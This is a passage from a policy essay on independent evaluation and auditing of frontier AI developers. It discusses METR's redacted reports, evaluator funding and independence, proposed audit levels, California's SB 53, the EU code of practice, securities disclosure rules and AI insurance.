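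METR also has the right to say whether its conclusions depended on redacted evidence. In *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), which covers its pilot with four companies, METR could report that the companies had removed nothing important to its conclusions apart from cases noted in the text. It couldn't say that about its study of Anthropic's research speed. For that study, METR published a table of the important evidence it could and couldn't discuss, but found some redactions hard even to describe without revealing what had been removed. Readers learn how much evidence is missing but can't judge whether METR interpreted it correctly.

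A developer can also change a report without deleting facts. According to *Контроль публикаций отчетов о рисках ИИ OpenAI и Anthropic*, a Russian-language summary of the Reuters story, OpenAI altered the structure, tone and emphasis of a report on an incident involving Hugging Face, and cut private information. The researchers said their main conclusions were unchanged, but many readers take their impression of a danger from the tone and from what comes first.

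### The case for secrecy

The companies worry mainly that evaluators working in their offices could carry secrets to rivals. Reuters reports proposals to guard against this by having company employees watch the evaluators at work and barring evaluators stationed at one developer from working at another at the same time. Anthropic gives another reason for secrecy, that some safety information could help people with malicious intentions.

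These worries have some basis. METR has worked with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Meta and Amazon, so a leak from METR could expose several competitors at once. It also disclosed two security incidents in 2026. Attackers stole a key that gave access to publicly available models, and later probed its systems. METR believes they reached nothing sensitive, but a company about to hand over its training methods could reasonably want proof.

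Outside checks are complicated by the overlap between safety evidence and trade secrets. To show how fast AI is speeding up research, an evaluator has to describe what makes the research faster, which rivals would like to know. A company can also cite secrecy as a respectable reason to hide an embarrassing finding, and outsiders can't tell whether it was protecting a secret or avoiding embarrassment.

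A ban on evaluators working with two developers would also hurt the public, because nobody could check whether one company's "low" risk is another's "moderate". The American study of bank loans could find understated risks because it compared many banks' estimates for the same borrower, and METR's pilot with four companies allowed a similar comparison. Applying the ban to individual staff members instead of whole organizations would protect secrets almost as well and still let the organization compare results.

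AI Evaluator Forum's *Minimum Conditions for Embedding Evaluators* (2026), a letter signed by more than 100 researchers and heads of organizations, proposes a compromise. Companies could redact reports only to protect intellectual property, security, privacy, customers' information and public safety, and only within a time limit. Evaluators would have the same access as senior employees who assess similar risks, and could speak directly to the company's board. Companies could not threaten to sue evaluators or cut off their funding for reaching unflattering conclusions. The signatories include the Nobel Prize winner Geoffrey Hinton and the computer scientist Stuart Russell, but also the heads of several organizations that do evaluations and would benefit from more of them.

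The clause on intellectual property still lets developers redact a lot. Anthropic said its redactions to METR's study removed confidential information that could speed up rivals, so it could have made all or most of them under the letter's terms. A time limit on redactions would help more, since a research method that is valuable when it is redacted may be common knowledge a year later.

### Who pays the evaluator?

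METR took no money from Anthropic for its eleven-week study, though Anthropic supplied free tokens (the units in which developers charge for the use of their models). In August 2026 METR announced that it had raised commitments of about $71 million in six months, so it doesn't need Anthropic's money. But it does need access, and a developer might not grant access again to an evaluator that publishes a harsh report.

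Commercial evaluators are in a weaker position. Stan reports that Anthropic named Faculty, part of the consulting firm Accenture, as its first embedded evaluator. Anthropic is paying for the work, and The Next Web reports that Anthropic admitted in the same announcement that evaluation shouldn't work this way.

The researcher Joe Bak-Coleman argues that even evaluators who refuse payment aren't independent. The AI Evaluator Forum, which organized the September letter, has twelve member organizations. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation* (Bak-Coleman, 2026) points to overlapping board members, former employees of AI developers, and a shared dependence on charities associated with effective altruism, a movement that gives high priority to existential risks. One member's chief executive was once a policy adviser at OpenAI. *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2* (Bak-Coleman,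 2026) objects that the employment check in AEF-1, the forum's standard for independence, overlooks recent jobs at a developer and pending job offers. It also objects that donors may hold undisclosed stakes in AI companies, and that the standard can't stop an evaluator from softening a report to keep its access.

The objections about job offers and access are convincing. An evaluator who hopes to work at Anthropic next year has a reason to please it that a list of this year's payments won't show. The objection about charities is harder to use, because the interests it identifies conflict. Donors who own AI shares might prefer a low risk estimate, while those who give because they think AI is dangerous might prefer a high one. METR's record doesn't settle which interest matters more. In its reviews in May and November 2026, METR agreed with Anthropic's overall rating for automated research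 but each time disputed something important in the report.

Gujarat's experiment suggests a better arrangement, in which a central fund would pay evaluators a fixed fee, someone other than the developer would assign them, and a second team would repeat a sample of their tests. This would be harder to do for AI, because only a handful of companies build the most advanced systems and few organizations can evaluate them. Gujarat had hundreds of factories and many firms able to measure smoke, so one auditor could easily replace another. If only three evaluators were qualified, assigning them at random wouldn't give them much independence from the developers, who would meet the same three every year. Rechecks are easier to arrange. A second evaluator could rerun a tenth of the tests on the same version of the model, which would show any large disagreement within weeks.

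### Turning evaluations into audits

Brundage, Dreksler and colleagues proposed a fuller system in *Frontier AI Auditing* (January 2026). An auditor would use private information to verify a company's claims about safety and security and to judge its practices against outside standards. Audits would cover the whole company, including models it uses only internally, because a model can do harm before release. Auditors would state the assumptions each finding depends on, and the finding would expire when those assumptions stopped being true.

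Brundage and colleagues propose four AI Assurance Levels, which grade audits by how much the auditor takes on trust. At the lowest level, the auditor relies heavily on what the company provides and can mostly draw conclusions about one particular system. At the second, the auditor uses more private information and covers risks across the company. At the highest, the auditor could rule out significant deception by the company. They describe the first level as the best of current practice and recommend the second as a near-term goal for the leading developers. The top two aren't yet technically feasible.

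A grade of this kind would help readers decide how much to discount a claim. "Reviewed by an independent evaluator" can now mean a few days with a finished model or eleven weeks inside the company. But readers might also mistake a low-level audit for a guarantee. Even METR's study, which had unusually deep access, relied on data Anthropic had chosen to collect.

Brundage and colleagues also want auditors to disclose financial ties, observe a cooling-off period when they move to or from a developer, and work under standard terms that stop companies from shopping for a lenient auditor. They call for urgent work on ways to pay auditors that make them less dependent on the companies they audit. A nonprofit "auditor of auditors" would set standards and could take away an auditor's accreditation. It would be modeled on the board that has overseen the auditors of American public companies since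 the accounting scandals of the early 2000s. That board can compare a company's accounts with bank statements and invoices, but AI auditors have no agreed way to measure whether a system would escape human control. Ajeya Cotra's objection, that current safety claims are too vague to audit, also applies here. The lead author runs an institute devoted to AI auditing, and many of the co-authors work for evaluators, so the recommendations would benefit their own field.

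Demis Hassabis compares his proposed standards body, which would test advanced models before release, to the Financial Industry Regulatory Authority (FINRA), which American brokers fund and the government supervises. *What AI labs' safety pledges still don't solve* (Rubio-Licht, 2026) reports that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic were discussing such a body by September 2026. The comparison has two weaknesses. Brokers who deal with the public have to join FINRA, which can fine or expel them, while Hassabis's reviews would begin as voluntary. FINRA also oversees thousands of firms, so no single one can dominate it, but three or four developers could easily dominate a body that depended on their fees and expertise.

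Miranda Bogen of the Center for Democracy and Technology, a nonprofit, told Rubio-Licht that outside testers can find faults but "can't change companies' behavior" without other tools. She wants rules that require companies to fix the faults and a way to report failed checks to the people affected. Anthropic faced no penalty, for example, when METR reviewed its February risk report and objected that the evidence didn't support the conclusion. METR did expect Anthropic to correct a smaller problem, the miscounted survey answer, and published both its original review and one that allowed for the correction.

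Elon Musk has proposed that rival developers, including several Chinese ones, test one another's models before release. Competitors have a strong incentive to find flaws, while paid auditors tend to favor their clients. But competitors also have an incentive to exaggerate flaws, and they may agree to be lenient with each other because they will soon be tested themselves. Developers who don't trust METR with their secrets would be even less willing to show them to a rival.

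Congress could make outside checks compulsory. The FRONTIER Act, a bipartisan House proposal that OpenAI supports, would require leading developers to embed outside evaluators. For now, outside checks depend on developers' promises. In September, several companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence and pledged to work with external auditors or evaluators, but the accord doesn't specify how the evaluations should be done.

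### What the law already requires

California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act (SB 53) took effect in January 2026. Its main duties apply to developers with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that have trained a model with more than 10<sup>26</sup> computing operations. They must publish a plan for assessing catastrophic risks, defined as those that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or cause over $1 billion of damage in a single incident. With each new model, they must publish a summary of their risk assessment and say how much outside evaluators took part. They must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally.

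The law doesn't require an outside evaluation, so a company can comply by reporting that it had none. Companies may also redact trade secrets, but they must describe and justify the redactions where possible and keep the full version for five years. An investigator could later use that version to compare what a company published with what it knew.

SB 53 also forbids materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation. It exempts statements that were reasonable and made in good faith. The ban could therefore apply to a company that rated a risk "very low" in public and "substantial" in internal documents. It probably wouldn't apply to a sincere but optimistic estimate, or to most ratings too vague to be false. A $1 million penalty is also a small deterrent for a company worth hundreds of billions of dollars.

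Because SB 53 applies above a computing threshold, a developer can't avoid it by rating its own model as safe, just as a bank can't use optimistic risk estimates to push its capital requirement below the output floor. But the output floor makes the bank hold more capital, while SB 53 mostly makes the developer publish documents.

Europe's code goes further on outside review. Developers that sign the safety chapter agree to have independent evaluators test their most capable models, unless the model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a qualified evaluator despite an early search. They must also send the AI Office a report on each such model before selling it in Europe. The AI Act set August 2026 as the date from which the European Commission could fine developers for breaking the Act, by up to 3 percent of their worldwide sales or €15 million, whichever is higher.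 OpenAI, Anthropic and Google signed the code in 2025, and Meta refused. The exemption for developers that can't find an evaluator is a weakness while evaluators are scarce, since it may often apply. Most of what the AI Office receives stays private, so Europe's regulators may learn much more about developers' estimates than the public does.

### What a company tells its investors

A company's forecasts to investors carry more legal risk than its forecasts in a blog post, but American law limits that risk. In 1995, Congress gave public companies a safe harbor for forward-looking statements so that fear of lawsuits wouldn't stop them from publishing forecasts. Investors generally can't win a lawsuit over a forecast that proved wrong if the company labeled it as a forecast and added meaningful warnings, or if they can't prove that the company knew it was false.

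The safe harbor doesn't cover a company's first sale of shares to the public. Investors who lose money can sue over a material false statement or misleading omission in the offering documents without proving that the company intended to deceive them. Courts still give some weight to specific warnings printed beside a forecast, and they treat opinions more leniently than statements of fact. Under a 2015 Supreme Court ruling, a sincere opinion isn't false just because it turns out wrong, but it can mislead if the company leaves out facts that undercut its basis. "We believe the risk is low" could therefore mislead investors if the company's main evidence was a survey of 16 employees and it didn't say so.

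These rules give a company going public a reason to leave early dates out of its prospectus, the document that describes the company to buyers of its shares, and to include every danger its lawyers can think of. Anthropic's filing fits this pattern. In it, the company warned about inadequate safeguards and sounded closer to crossing the research threshold than it had in its public August report. The filing is better evidence of what the company considers possible than of what it considers likely, because listing an unlikely danger does the company little harm.

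Risk disclosures in a prospectus, like the rule that made companies reveal what their pension funds held, give outsiders information they can use to question an optimistic estimate. But pension disclosures gave percentages that anyone could compare with the assumed return, whereas a prospectus usually lists risks without probabilities. Securities law also protects investors, who can lose no more than they paid for their shares. A developer could warn them fully and still impose a large risk on everyone else.

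Consumer law covers some of that gap. The Federal Trade Commission can act against companies that deceive their customers, which could include making false claims about a product's safety. The commission, too, would find it easier to challenge a specific claim, such as that a filter was running when it wasn't, than a rating of "low".

### Whether insurers will take the bet

An insurer that covered harm from AI would have to price the risk, and would lose money if it set the price too low. Suppose a developer buys $1 billion of cover for a year at a premium of $15 million, of which $5 million pays for the insurer's costs and profit. The other $10 million covers expected claims, so the insurer must think the chance of a full payout is about 1 percent. If the developer calls its risk "very low", readers can compare that description with the insurer's estimate. Like the accounting rule that replaced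 assumed pension returns with a bond yield, this substitutes a price for an interested party's opinion.

No such market price exists yet for catastrophic AI risks. Some insurers have asked regulators to let them exclude AI from ordinary policies. Brundage and colleagues want governments to approve or reject those requests quickly, and to require developers that sell to the state to carry insurance that explicitly covers AI risks. Businesses could then no longer assume that their existing policies cover those risks. A refusal to insure is some evidence that insurers consider the risk high, but it may only mean that they have no past losses from which to calculate a premium.

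Specialist firms have begun to sell insurance against everyday failures of AI systems, and claims may soon be common enough for insurers to price the risk. This could produce good estimates of how often an AI agent makes a costly mistake, but much less information about the risk of a disaster. With $1 billion of cover, the insurer pays the same amount whether the damage is $1 billion or $1 trillion, so the premium reflects the chance of reaching the limit but not how far the damage could exceed it. The insurer may also depend on the developer for most of what it knows about the model. Until it has its own claims data, it would need the same access as METR and would face the same arguments over secrets.
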